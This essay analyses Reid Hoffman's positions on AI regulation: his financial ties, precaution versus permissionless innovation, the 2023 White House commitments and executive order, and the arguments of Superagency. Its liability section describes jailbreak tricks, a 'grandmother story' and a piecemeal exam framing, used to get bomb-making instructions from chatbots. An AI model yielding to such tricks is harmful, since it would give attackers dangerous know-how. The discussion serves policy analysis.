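# Reid Hoffman on AI regulation and government oversight

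## Hoffman's part in the AI industry and the dispute over when to regulate

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist, best known for co-founding the professional network LinkedIn. He argues that companies should release AI to the public in stages and that governments should regulate it mainly in response to harms they can observe, while treating a few extreme dangers more strictly. He makes this argument most fully in *Superagency*, a book he published with Greg Beato in January 2025. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) wrote that AI carries "genuine existential risk" (a risk of human extinction) and that Americans are right to demand that the technology serve their needs.

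### Roles and financial interests

Hoffman makes these arguments as an industry insider, and he lists most of his connections in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to *Superagency*. He was one of the first donors to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when it began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. Hoffman led the first round of investment in it and joined the board, where he stayed until early 2023. When he left, he cited possible conflicts between the board seat, his venture firm's investments in other AI companies and his own new company, Inflection AI.

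Hoffman co-founded Inflection in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. Inflection built a chatbot called Pi and was one of the seven companies that signed safety pledges at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Hoffman was on Microsoft's board at the time.

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after the company bought LinkedIn. Between 2019 and early 2023 he sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI while the two were building a partnership. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he counted helping the two companies trust each other among the highlights of his time as a director. According to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, Hoffman told the company on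 June 2 that he would not stand for re-election, and his decision did not come from any disagreement with management. He remains a director until the shareholders' meeting, which is scheduled for December 8, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page. He said he is leaving because he would rather build Manas AI, a drug discovery company he launched in January 2025, than do governance work. He expects to keep helping Microsoft informally.

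Hoffman is also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported his statement that Greylock has invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2026 an interviewer introduced him as an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026. A 0.01% holding would be worth $130 million at that valuation.

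### The objection from self-interest

Someone with these holdings stands to lose if governments slow AI down, and so has a reason to look for arguments against doing so. Hoffman raises this objection himself in the book's introduction. He writes that critics might call his optimism hype and his idealism a way to earn a return, and might think his roles give him an ongoing incentive to talk up the benefits and play down the dangers. In *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, Lichtenberg (2026) also relays his view that OpenAI and Anthropic both have room to win, then adds that Hoffman "has a vested interest" in the positions he was arguing.

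Hoffman replies that he invests in AI because he thinks it can do people a great deal of good. He says he has watched its progress at first hand, and that he stays alert to the dangers because he wants the technology to succeed in ways that benefit society broadly.

This is a fairly good answer to the charge of insincerity. Hoffman first gave money to OpenAI as a donation to a nonprofit, four years before it had a for-profit arm to invest in, which is what one would expect from someone who held his beliefs before he profited from them. An investor in AI also has something to lose from an AI disaster, and people who have sat on the boards of AI companies know things about them that outsiders don't.

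But a sincere belief can still be biased, and the reply is much weaker on that point. People who judged AI too dangerous in 2019 were unlikely to lead an investment round in it, so early investors' views are a skewed sample, however sincerely they hold them. If a company releases a product too early, part of the harm falls on people who own none of its shares, while a delay costs shareholders directly. Wanting AI to go well overall does not remove that difference. Hoffman adds that he is ready to adapt if necessary, but he does not name the evidence that would make him do so. The same introduction, explaining why it is so hard to get groups to agree on restraining a technology, describes every group as "adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good," which would include investors.

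Hoffman's stake in AI companies can't predict which policies he will favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using public fear to obtain rules that would suit itself. Hoffman answered that Anthropic was "one of the good guys" and that it, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely. He had a financial tie or a board seat at three of those four companies. But Anthropic was, as Nolan notes, the only major lab to support SB 53, a California law that requires more openness from leading AI developers, so Hoffman was defending a company that wanted more regulation than the White House did. A critic can attribute this to self-interest too, because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a newcomer out of business. But if opposing a rule and supporting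 it both count as signs of self-interest, readers can learn very little from Hoffman's stake alone about whether the rule is good.

It seems more useful to treat Hoffman's holdings as a reason to look for independent support for his claims. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models on security grounds, and Hoffman complained that the order followed no visible principle and singled out one company. He was an investor in Anthropic, so his complaint alone is weak evidence that the order was unfair. He was also an investor in Anthropic's main rival, which the order did not affect, so his financial interests were mixed even here. Lichtenberg provides better evidence, reporting that cybersecurity experts widely criticised the order as disproportionate.

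### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Hoffman's position is part of an older dispute about how the law should treat a new technology before anyone knows how much harm it will cause.

Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may build and release new things without asking permission first, and that society deals with problems as they appear. Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, defends it for AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front. His main argument is that engineers learn how things fail by using them and improve the design with what they learn. A rule that forbids use until the designer has removed every fault therefore prevents them from learning about faults this way. Thierer thinks such a rule restricts products over harms that never occur and still misses harms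 that nobody predicted. The lost benefits are also hard to see, because no one can identify the people whom an unbuilt product would have helped.

Thierer generally prefers remedies after harm occurs to restraints beforehand. Courts can award damages, agencies can order recalls, and consumer protection law applies to AI products as it does to others. But Thierer thinks the strictest controls are right where the likely harm is, for instance, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb, and puts autonomous weapons in that class. This exception may be wider than Thierer intends, because many ordinary products, especially medical ones, threaten life and limb when they go wrong.

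The opposing position is the precautionary principle. Much of the argument about it is confused because the name covers rules of very different strength. Thierer describes a strong version, which shifts the burden of proof onto developers by barring them from proceeding until they prove that their technology will cause no theoretical harm. Thierer finds the classic formulation in a 1998 statement from a conference at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin. The one sentence Thierer quotes from it sounds milder because it calls only for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. But the statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, which makes it a strong version too.

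Most governments have accepted a much weaker version of the precautionary principle. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) takes it from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Strictly, this only rules out one excuse for waiting. Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, infers from the wording that the principle applies only where the possible harm is grave and the science unsettled, and that it openly favours health and the environment over commercial interests. He also reads it as calling for more careful reasoning about what to do, which need not end in a ban, since precaution is "about steering innovation, not blocking it." That reasoning applies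 to every option, including doing nothing.

Critics complain that this is vague because it doesn't specify what counts as "serious". Stirling replies that general legal principles such as proportionality are vague in the same way, and that all of them need detailed procedures to make them work. That seems right, but if the outcome depends on the procedures, then accepting weak precaution settles little, and a nervous regulator could use it to justify almost as much delay as the strong version. Thierer's worry that rules will accumulate until nothing can proceed is about practice, so careful wording doesn't resolve it.

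Take an AI medical assistant, an app that listens to a patient's symptoms and advises whether to see a doctor. (Many countries already have medical-device laws that might cover it. Leave those aside.)

| Rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | The developer tests as much as it sees fit and needs no approval. | Injured patients can sue, agencies can order a recall, and the developer fixes the faults that come to light. |
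| Weak precaution | If there are credible but unproven signs of serious harm, the regulator may set conditions, such as a specific test or a limit to minor complaints. It must also weigh the harm of leaving patients without the app. | The regulator tightens or relaxes the conditions as evidence comes in. |
| Strong precaution | The developer must show that the app is safe. Until then nobody may use it. | The developer must keep showing it, or withdraw the app. |

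Suppose the app has a hidden fault that makes it reassure someone who is having a heart attack with unusual symptoms once in every 20,000 conversations. A trial with 5,000 patients would have about a 78% chance of containing no such case, and the app would then pass. A million conversations after release would contain about fifty. This is Thierer's point about learning, and it counts against strong precaution, which could keep a helpful app from patients for years and still let the fault through.

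The same numbers are a problem for permissionless innovation, because the fault is discovered only through what happens to the fifty people. Even then, it may stay hidden for a long time unless somebody compares the app's advice with hospital records, since a patient who goes home reassured and dies there files no complaint. Weak precaution has an advantage in this case because doctors already know that heart attacks can look unusual. A regulator could ask the developer to test the app on a few thousand such cases before release, which costs little and doesn't depend on luck. Weak precaution would not have this advantage with a fault that no one had imagined.

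Hoffman's preferred method, iterative deployment, means releasing a product in stages and correcting it along the way. It could fit either permissionless innovation or weak precaution, depending largely on who decides when the next stage begins. If the developer decides, it is permissionless innovation carried out with some care, but if a public authority can hold back the next stage, it is close to what Stirling defends. The difference matters because, according to Stirling, established interests are best placed to get their own picture of the risks accepted as the scientific one.

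### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

In a January 2025 talk at Wharton, Hoffman divided people in the AI debate into four groups, according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Doomers think AI threatens human existence and should be stopped. Gloomers expect it to arrive regardless and to bring job losses and human displacement. Zoomers want to develop it as fast as possible. Hoffman counts himself among the Bloomers, who are optimistic but careful, "driving forward while tapping the brakes."

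The labels are useful, and Hoffman uses them in a fairly friendly way. He told the audience that he wanted all four groups to take part because different perspectives lead to better outcomes. But he is a participant in the debate classifying people who disagree with him, and he places his own group in the sensible middle. The labels also conflate what people expect from AI with what they want done about it. Someone who expects enormous benefits and wants a licensing system doesn't clearly fit any of the four groups. Stirling, who wants to steer technology without blocking it, might count as a bloomer but favours far more public control than Hoffman does. Hoffman himself said in 2026 that the existential risk is genuine, as the doomers believe, without endorsing their remedy.

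Hoffman's brakes metaphor left open who is driving, but he hinted at an answer at the end of the same talk. He compared AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China, with Europe trying to be the referee. He said that referees never win and advised the Europeans to get on the field.

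## 2023 and 2024: advice to the Biden administration and support for its AI policy

By the spring of 2023 Hoffman was advising two senior members of the Biden administration on AI. He described the advice to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded on May 9 that year. When Cowen asked which part of the government should regulate AI products, Hoffman said he expected every department to need some role, but for now he would have the Department of Commerce lead, with some attention from the national security side. His main reason was that Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, was capable and understood the technology reasonably well. He also mentioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards. NIST seems the better reason, because it remains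 in place when a secretary leaves with the administration.

Hoffman said he had told both Raimondo and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the "slow down" narrative was dangerous because so many improvements, including safer AI, lay ahead. He thought officials should ask what the country needed protection from, and his own first answer was bad actors using AI. Hoffman's account of these private conversations is evidence of what he recommended, but it doesn't show how far anyone listened.

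Hoffman argued that AI should advance quickly because it also helps defenders. An assistant on a phone could warn its owner that a call from a child asking for money looks like fraud. But the argument only works if defenders gain more from fast progress than attackers do, and Hoffman said only that this would "hopefully" be the case. His own example shows the difficulty, since a fraudster can use a new voice-cloning tool the day it comes out, while the warning helps only people who have installed the assistant.

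For some years, Hoffman had wanted a secretary of technology with more standing than the existing chief technology officer. He also thought the executive branch in general should become stronger in response to the rise of technology.

Hoffman's most restrictive advice in the interview was about AI that runs with no person in charge. Cowen gave the harmless example of an ownerless bot that proofreads papers for free. Hoffman urged caution before allowing either autonomy or code that improves itself. He expected one of the earliest regulations to require that some person own and answer for every AI. Cowen objected that owners die, companies go bankrupt and some bots would be untraceable, so it might be better to legalise ownerless bots and tax their income. Hoffman agreed that such bots were technically possible but would not give them legal rights. If someone had already released a bot that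 was evolving unsupervised, he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today."

His reason was that nobody yet knew how safe such systems were, and he was thinking more of hacking than of human extinction. This is an argument for restraint before anyone has been hurt, which is close to the weak precaution Stirling defends. Such restraint would also apply to people with good intentions, like the owner of Cowen's proofreading bot.

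### Liability and the test set

Cowen had also asked who should be liable when someone uses a chatbot to build a bomb. He pointed out that nobody can sue Google if the bomber found the instructions through a search. Hoffman proposed an extensive set of safety tests, including attempts to get a model to help with a bomb. The developer would be responsible for harms the tests covered, and the user for any others.

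Suppose the set includes a plain request for bomb-making instructions. Suppose it also includes a trick that Hoffman described, in which the user claims that a grandmother used to tell bedtime stories about making explosives and asks for the recipe. A man uses the grandmother story, gets working instructions and injures a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper can claim against the developer, which had the trick on its list and released a model on which it still worked. (The bomber has committed a crime either way.)

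Now suppose the bomber gets the same instructions with a new trick, asking for them in pieces as answers to an imaginary chemistry exam. Nothing in the set resembles this trick, so only the bomber is liable. He is probably in prison with little money, and the shopkeeper gets nothing, although the injury and the instructions are the same as before.

It isn't clear what the set includes. If it is a list of exact prompts, rewording one of them puts the harm outside the set. If it is a list of outcomes, such as giving anyone bomb-making instructions, it covers every trick, and the developer is liable for every bomb made with the model's help. Hoffman presumably meant something in between. He also said that getting help with a bomb should be difficult but might not be impossible. A model that refuses the grandmother story 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in most tests, but someone who tries it 1,000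 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer. Hoffman's wording doesn't settle whether the developer would be liable for a resulting bomb or would have met its legal duty by passing the test.

He did not tell Cowen who would write the tests. Developers know the most about how their models fail, but they would be setting the limits of their own liability, and every test they left out could save them money. NIST has no such motive and is part of the Commerce Department, Hoffman's choice, but it would depend on developers for much of its information and would probably be slow. In October 2023, the government gave NIST 270 days for a related job, writing guidelines for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm).

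That is a long time in this field, because a new trick can spread online in days. Cowen asked whether the spread of such knowledge would leave no standard at all. Hoffman compared the problem to cybersecurity, where attack and defence are in an arms race, and repeated that this was a reason to move fast. It is also a reason to update the tests often, but he gave no schedule. If the tests were updated yearly, developers would not be liable for a year for a trick that appeared the day after an update, however many people used it. One fix would be to add each trick to the tests automatically, say 30 days after someone reports it to the developer. This would give the developer time to fix the fault and a reason to do so.

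The boundary would encourage developers to work hard on the listed failures, and would let them and their insurers estimate what they might owe, which matters most to small companies. But developers would not be liable for unlisted failures. Searching for new tricks and reporting them would add to the list of things a developer could be sued for, which would discourage it from looking. Concern for reputation gives developers a reason to search, and the law could add another by making them liable for any fault that a reasonable search would have found. Courts would then have to decide what search was reasonable, and the test set would no longer settle liability by itself.

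Cowen asked Hoffman about an AI that books a nonrefundable holiday in Hawaii that the user didn't want. Hoffman thought the developer should be accountable, because it could easily have the AI ask for confirmation first. More generally, he would make developers liable wherever they can protect individuals much better than individuals can protect themselves.

This principle also covers faults that nobody listed. If the medical app's rare hidden fault was not in the test set, the test-set rule would leave the loss with the patient, who had no means of detecting it, whereas Hoffman's general principle would probably put it on the developer. The two ideas are consistent if the test set is only a minimum, so that failing a listed test is enough to make a developer liable but passing them all is not a complete defence. Hoffman did not put it that way, and his sentence about harms outside the set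 suggests the opposite.

### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the official fact sheet, which lists eight pledges. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. The remaining pledges were to develop ways to identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

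Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and the government was in a poor position to notice if they did. The White House admitted that it had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action."

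Inflection's signature is weak evidence of what Hoffman thought. Suleyman, the chief executive, represented the company at the White House (Yao, 2023, *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*), and a young company had reasons to appear beside Google and Microsoft whatever its founders believed. Hoffman's own statements are better evidence. In October 2023, he and Suleyman both urged governments to regulate powerful AI, according to Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi* (2023). He called the administration's approach "unusually wise" in January 2024, in Masters of Scale's *Inside Reid Hoffman’s meeting with President Biden*. He liked that it had begun by bringing companies in and pressing them for substantive commitments.

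Companies have a mixed record of keeping these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each from the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and Inflection was one of eleven companies that scored zero on it.

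A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public documents showing that a company had done what it promised. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and Inflection had lost most of its staff nine months before the study's December 2024 cut-off. So the scores don't prove that companies broke their promises, but they do suggest that outsiders could not verify nearly half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the pledges.

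Another weakness of the July wording was that it covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models never exceeded that level could have kept its promises without changing anything. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Hoffman's praise is reasonable if the commitments were a quick first step towards binding rules, but it is harder to defend if they were meant to be enough on their own.

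### The 2023 executive order

Some binding rules followed on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its central safety provision applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models that could also threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red teaming carried out under NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

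The order set a provisional reporting threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second had to report them too. Such a cluster running at its theoretical maximum would reach the main threshold in a little under twelve days. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before the model exists. The order told the commerce secretary to update the threshold regularly.

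None of these reporting rules required a company to wait for permission before releasing a model, which helps explain why so much of the industry accepted them. The order, as published in the Federal Register, was also mild on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It required only a public consultation and a report on them, although Hoffman had told Cowen that open-source AI was less safe than AI accessed through a company with safety provisions.

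In November, weeks after the order and shortly after meeting Biden, Hoffman called himself "a 95%-98% supporter" of it, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023). He endorsed the reporting, the red teaming and voluntary commitments that the government might eventually enforce under the Defense Production Act. His stated reservation was about a role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In December he called the order a "very good start" and the right kind of approach to critical technologies, according to Sternlicht (2023) in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*. At the same event he warned against letting talk of risk crowd out the benefits.

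This support suggests that Hoffman accepts some rules before harm appears. The reporting duties were compulsory, and they depended on a model's size and possible dangers, whether or not it had hurt anyone. But they were a light burden on developers compared with a licence, so his support for them doesn't show that he would have accepted a licensing requirement.

The order was fragile because it rested mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and a later president could cancel it without asking Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who supported the order, said that Congress also had to act to put such standards into law, in a reaction that the White House (2023) published with others the next day. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Hoffman's idea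 of enforcing the commitments under the same Act would have had the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on AI resemble tasks in the one he revoked.

### The dispute over Lina Khan

Hoffman's objection to the FTC turned into a public quarrel in July 2024, days after Kamala Harris became the Democrats' presumptive presidential nominee. Hoffman had given $7 million to the main fundraising group behind her. In *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris*, Egan reported for CNN that Hoffman said he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, the agency's chair. "Antitrust is fine," he said, but waging war was not. Senator Bernie Sanders accused him of arrogance. Hoffman said he had not pressed Harris directly on replacing Khan.

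Hoffman had an obvious conflict of interest, because he was asking for the removal of an official whose agency was examining a deal in which he had ties to both sides. Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Microsoft’s Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft and Inflection had structured their $650 million deal to avoid scrutiny. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the investigation to CNN. Britain's competition authority opened its own inquiry that July (Fortune, 2024).

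Hoffman's view can't have started with the deal between Microsoft and Inflection, because he had objected to the FTC's role four months earlier. But he was already on Microsoft's board by then, and the FTC had tried to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. His complaint may still be right, but his own word is weak evidence for it.

### Praise for the order and agreement that regulation should ease

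On January 30, 2025, ten days after the revocation, Hoffman said at an event that the Biden order had been "very well developed and handled" (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*). He liked that officials had brought in the leading labs and pressed them on the main risks, and he approved of security plans, red teaming and monitoring at very large scale. He expected the vast majority of the companies to continue these practices despite the revocation.

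If he was right about that, the revocation did limited damage to safety at the companies that continued testing. But the government still lost its power to demand test results, including from the minority of companies that might stop testing, whose tests it would most want to see.

Hoffman argued at the same event that people from industry must help shape regulation because nobody else really understands the technology, and that academics generally don't grasp its scale. He is partly right, since few outsiders have trained a very large model, but that is also a reason for government to build its own expertise. The order he was praising did some of that by requiring the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

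That same week, Hoffman appeared to say something quite different. In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, Liedtke (2025) asked him whether he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease the rigorous tech regulation of the Biden years. Hoffman replied, "I do," and said he hoped for much more "enablement of technology innovation".

The two remarks are compatible, though the second is careless. The question was about technology in general, and earlier in the interview Hoffman had complained about the Biden administration's hostility to cryptocurrency and its staff's attitude to large tech companies. He did not mention the AI order. Someone can think the FTC is too aggressive and still want AI developers to report their safety tests. Hoffman had said roughly that in November 2023, when he could not have been trying to please Trump.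 In July 2025 he was still saying that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats just said the party*).

Still, Trump had revoked the AI order only a week before Liedtke's interview appeared, and Hoffman agreed in it that regulation should ease, without calling for an exception for the order. Someone who read only that interview would not have known that he thought the order was good. He kept praising it later, when doing so could hardly have helped him with the new administration. Semafor's *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says* reports that in April 2025 he commended the order again and criticised Trump's advisers for their attacks on "woke" AI.

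## January 2025: the case in "Superagency" for learning from use

*Superagency* came out on January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump revoked the Biden order. The title refers to what happens when a technology gives so many people new abilities that everyone else benefits too. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), an interview about the book, Hoffman gives the example of the car, which lets its owner travel and also lets a doctor visit a patient who can't leave home.

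His case for regulating AI lightly at first has six steps:

1. People predict the effects of new technology badly, whether they are hopeful or afraid. (A factual claim.)
2. Bans and pauses need rival groups to cooperate, which is hard within a country and harder between countries. (A factual claim.)
3. When many people use a technology, they discover faults and benefits that its developers did not foresee. (A factual claim.)
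4. Developers then correct the faults, because they want to keep their users. (A factual claim about how companies behave.)
5. So innovation makes a technology safer. (A factual conclusion from steps 3 and 4.)
6. Governments should therefore let people use AI early and write most rules in response to what happens. (A judgment, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable in the meantime and who should bear it.)

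For the first step, Hoffman recalls the labour experts who warned in 1961 that automation would leave a growing number of Americans permanently unemployed. Unemployment is lower now than it was then. His example of the printing press helps him less, because the fifteenth-century critics who said it would spread heresy, weaken the clergy and destabilise society were largely right. Two days after the book came out, Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war had followed the printing press. He thinks printing was worth it anyway, and few people would disagree. But the example shows that people can foresee a serious harm, and so prepare for it, even if they are wrong to oppose the technology.

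On the second step, Hoffman compares global coordination to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. Such coordination is difficult, but under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder, because it is worth far more and has no obvious substitute. Still, this step is mainly an argument against a worldwide ban. A country can require a safety test for products sold in its own market without anyone else's agreement, and foreign companies would have to pass the test to sell there.

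The fourth step depends on whom the technology hurts. The interviewer asked Hoffman how one person's objection to ChatGPT could matter among so many users. He answered that developers watch what people use, avoid and complain about in the aggregate, and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. That is a good reason to expect them to fix what annoys customers, but less reason to expect them to fix what harms other people, who cannot switch to a competitor. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recounts the death in 1899 of a man named Bliss, who was knocked down and run over by a cab in which he was not a passenger.

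### "Innovation Is Safety" and the history of the car

*Superagency* (Hoffman and Beato, 2025) uses the fifth step, "Innovation Is Safety", as a chapter title. Hoffman told the interviewer that cars can go faster today partly because people invented better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts. Federal statistics on road deaths support part of this argument.

| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
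|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 31,000 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 33,000 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,000 | 7.2 |
| 1961 | 36,000 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 51,000 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 42,000 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 41,000 | 1.3 |

Between 1921 and 1961, before Congress had set any general safety standards for cars, the death rate per mile driven fell by about 80%. So an industry and its customers can learn a great deal without a national regulator. But innovation was hardly permissionless, since states and cities licensed drivers, set speed limits and put up traffic lights throughout those years.

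Then the rate rose by about 12% between 1961 and 1966. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars, and over the next fourteen years the rate fell by 39%. Other changes contributed, including the national speed limit of 1974 and better emergency medicine, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to the Act.

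With seat belts, innovation came before regulation. Ford sold them as an optional extra in its 1956 cars. Federal rules required them in new passenger cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. New York began requiring people to wear them in 1984, other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear them.

Hoffman accepts at least the first part of this history. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry had resisted seat belts and that the government was right to insist on them. This concedes more than he seems to notice, because the fourth step is that developers correct faults themselves. Carmakers knew about this fault and were already selling the remedy, yet still resisted a rule that would put it in every car. The analogy supports the more modest claim that companies are good at finding remedies and governments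 sometimes have to make them universal.

Total harm can also grow while the rate of harm falls. Road deaths almost quadrupled between 1921 and 1966, even though each mile became much safer, because Americans drove about seventeen times as far. The same could happen with AI. If dangerous answers from a chatbot became a quarter as common while people used it seventeen times as much, it would give about four times as many of them.

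The system Congress created for car safety in 1966 is less restrictive than licensing. Carmakers certify that their own new models meet the standards, and the government can test the cars and order recalls later. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents this system as able to support both safety and innovation. Hoffman could adopt it as a model for AI without giving up much of his argument, though he would have to accept standards that apply before a product goes on sale.

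He also has a point about the harm that waiting can do. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* counts more than 278,000 US road deaths from 2018 to 2024, and argues that Congress could have saved many of those people by passing two driverless car bills that it let fail. The loss from delay was smaller than that total suggests. If driverless cars had covered 1% of all miles and halved the death rate on them, they would have prevented about 1,400 of those deaths. That is still a lot of people, and a regulator deciding whether to delay something should count them.

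In another comparison, Hoffman and Beato point out that laws against robbery reduce muggings without ending them, and that regulation of AI can't remove all risk either. The Kirkus review of *Superagency* objects that the two domains are too different to compare. The comparison seems fair, but it helps the case for regulation, because nobody wants to repeal robbery laws just for failing to end muggings. The book also cites the licensing of doctors, who need permission before they can practice.

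### Tests before laws

The chapter "Testing, Testing, 1, 2, ∞" is about benchmarks, the standardised tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. According to SoBrief's *Superagency*, a machine-made summary, the argument is that a company that has complied with a rule has no further reason to improve, whereas a benchmark keeps developers competing in a "communal Olympics." In a favourable review, *Superagency*, Arango (2025) says that Hoffman proposes benchmarks as a first step, before legislators draft new laws.

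This makes sense where the benchmark measures the harm people are worried about. But a benchmark, like the trial of the medical app, can easily miss a rare fault. Developers can also tune a model to a public test without making it safer outside the test. And a developer can release a model that scored badly, unless somebody has the power to block the release.

### "Law Is Code"

This chapter's title reverses "code is law", a slogan from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argued that four forces regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture (the way things are built). Cohen (2021), in *Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, calls this a "simple, flat taxonomy". Unlike law, architecture doesn't need anyone to obey it. Stanford CIS (2010) gives the example of New York City, which set out to end a wave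 of rubbish bin thefts by bolting the bins to the pavement.

Online, the architecture is software. Some people will copy a film despite the legal penalty, but most of them can't if their video player has no copy function. Lessig meant this partly as a warning, because whoever writes the software makes rules for its users without a vote or a court.

Arango reports that Hoffman acknowledges code as a sort of law that builds limits into the technology itself. PrometheusRoot's *Superagency*, an unsigned summary, says the chapter also proposes that legislators work with companies to write laws that can be updated as the technology changes, the way software is.

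Faster updating would suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but some of the slowness of law protects people. A programmer can change a program overnight without asking its users, whereas people who must obey a law need time to learn of a change and a chance to object to it. Frequent revisions would also favour large companies, which can pay staff to keep track of them.

Automatic enforcement is harder to get right. A car that detects alcohol and won't start would prevent many deaths, and the rule would apply equally to everyone, including the police chief's son. But if the sensor wrongly stopped one sober driver in 10,000, it would strand 10,000 people in every 100 million journeys, some of them on their way to hospital. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* reports that US courts have found serious flaws in breathalysers and their software, and that manufacturers and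 courts have often refused to let defendants examine the code. AI could greatly increase the number of laws that machines enforce automatically.

Even a perfect sensor would have a drawback. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported on a conference where two authors argued that imperfect enforcement leaves a healthy amount of discretion. A police officer who learns that a speeding driver has a woman in labour in the back seat can let the driver go. The audience also discussed YouTube's automatic copyright system, which sometimes removes lawful videos. The law professor Harry Surden concluded that appealing a removal should be as easy as carrying one out. For the car, that might mean an override that lets the driver start the engine immediately and explain afterwards.

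### "Networked Autonomy"

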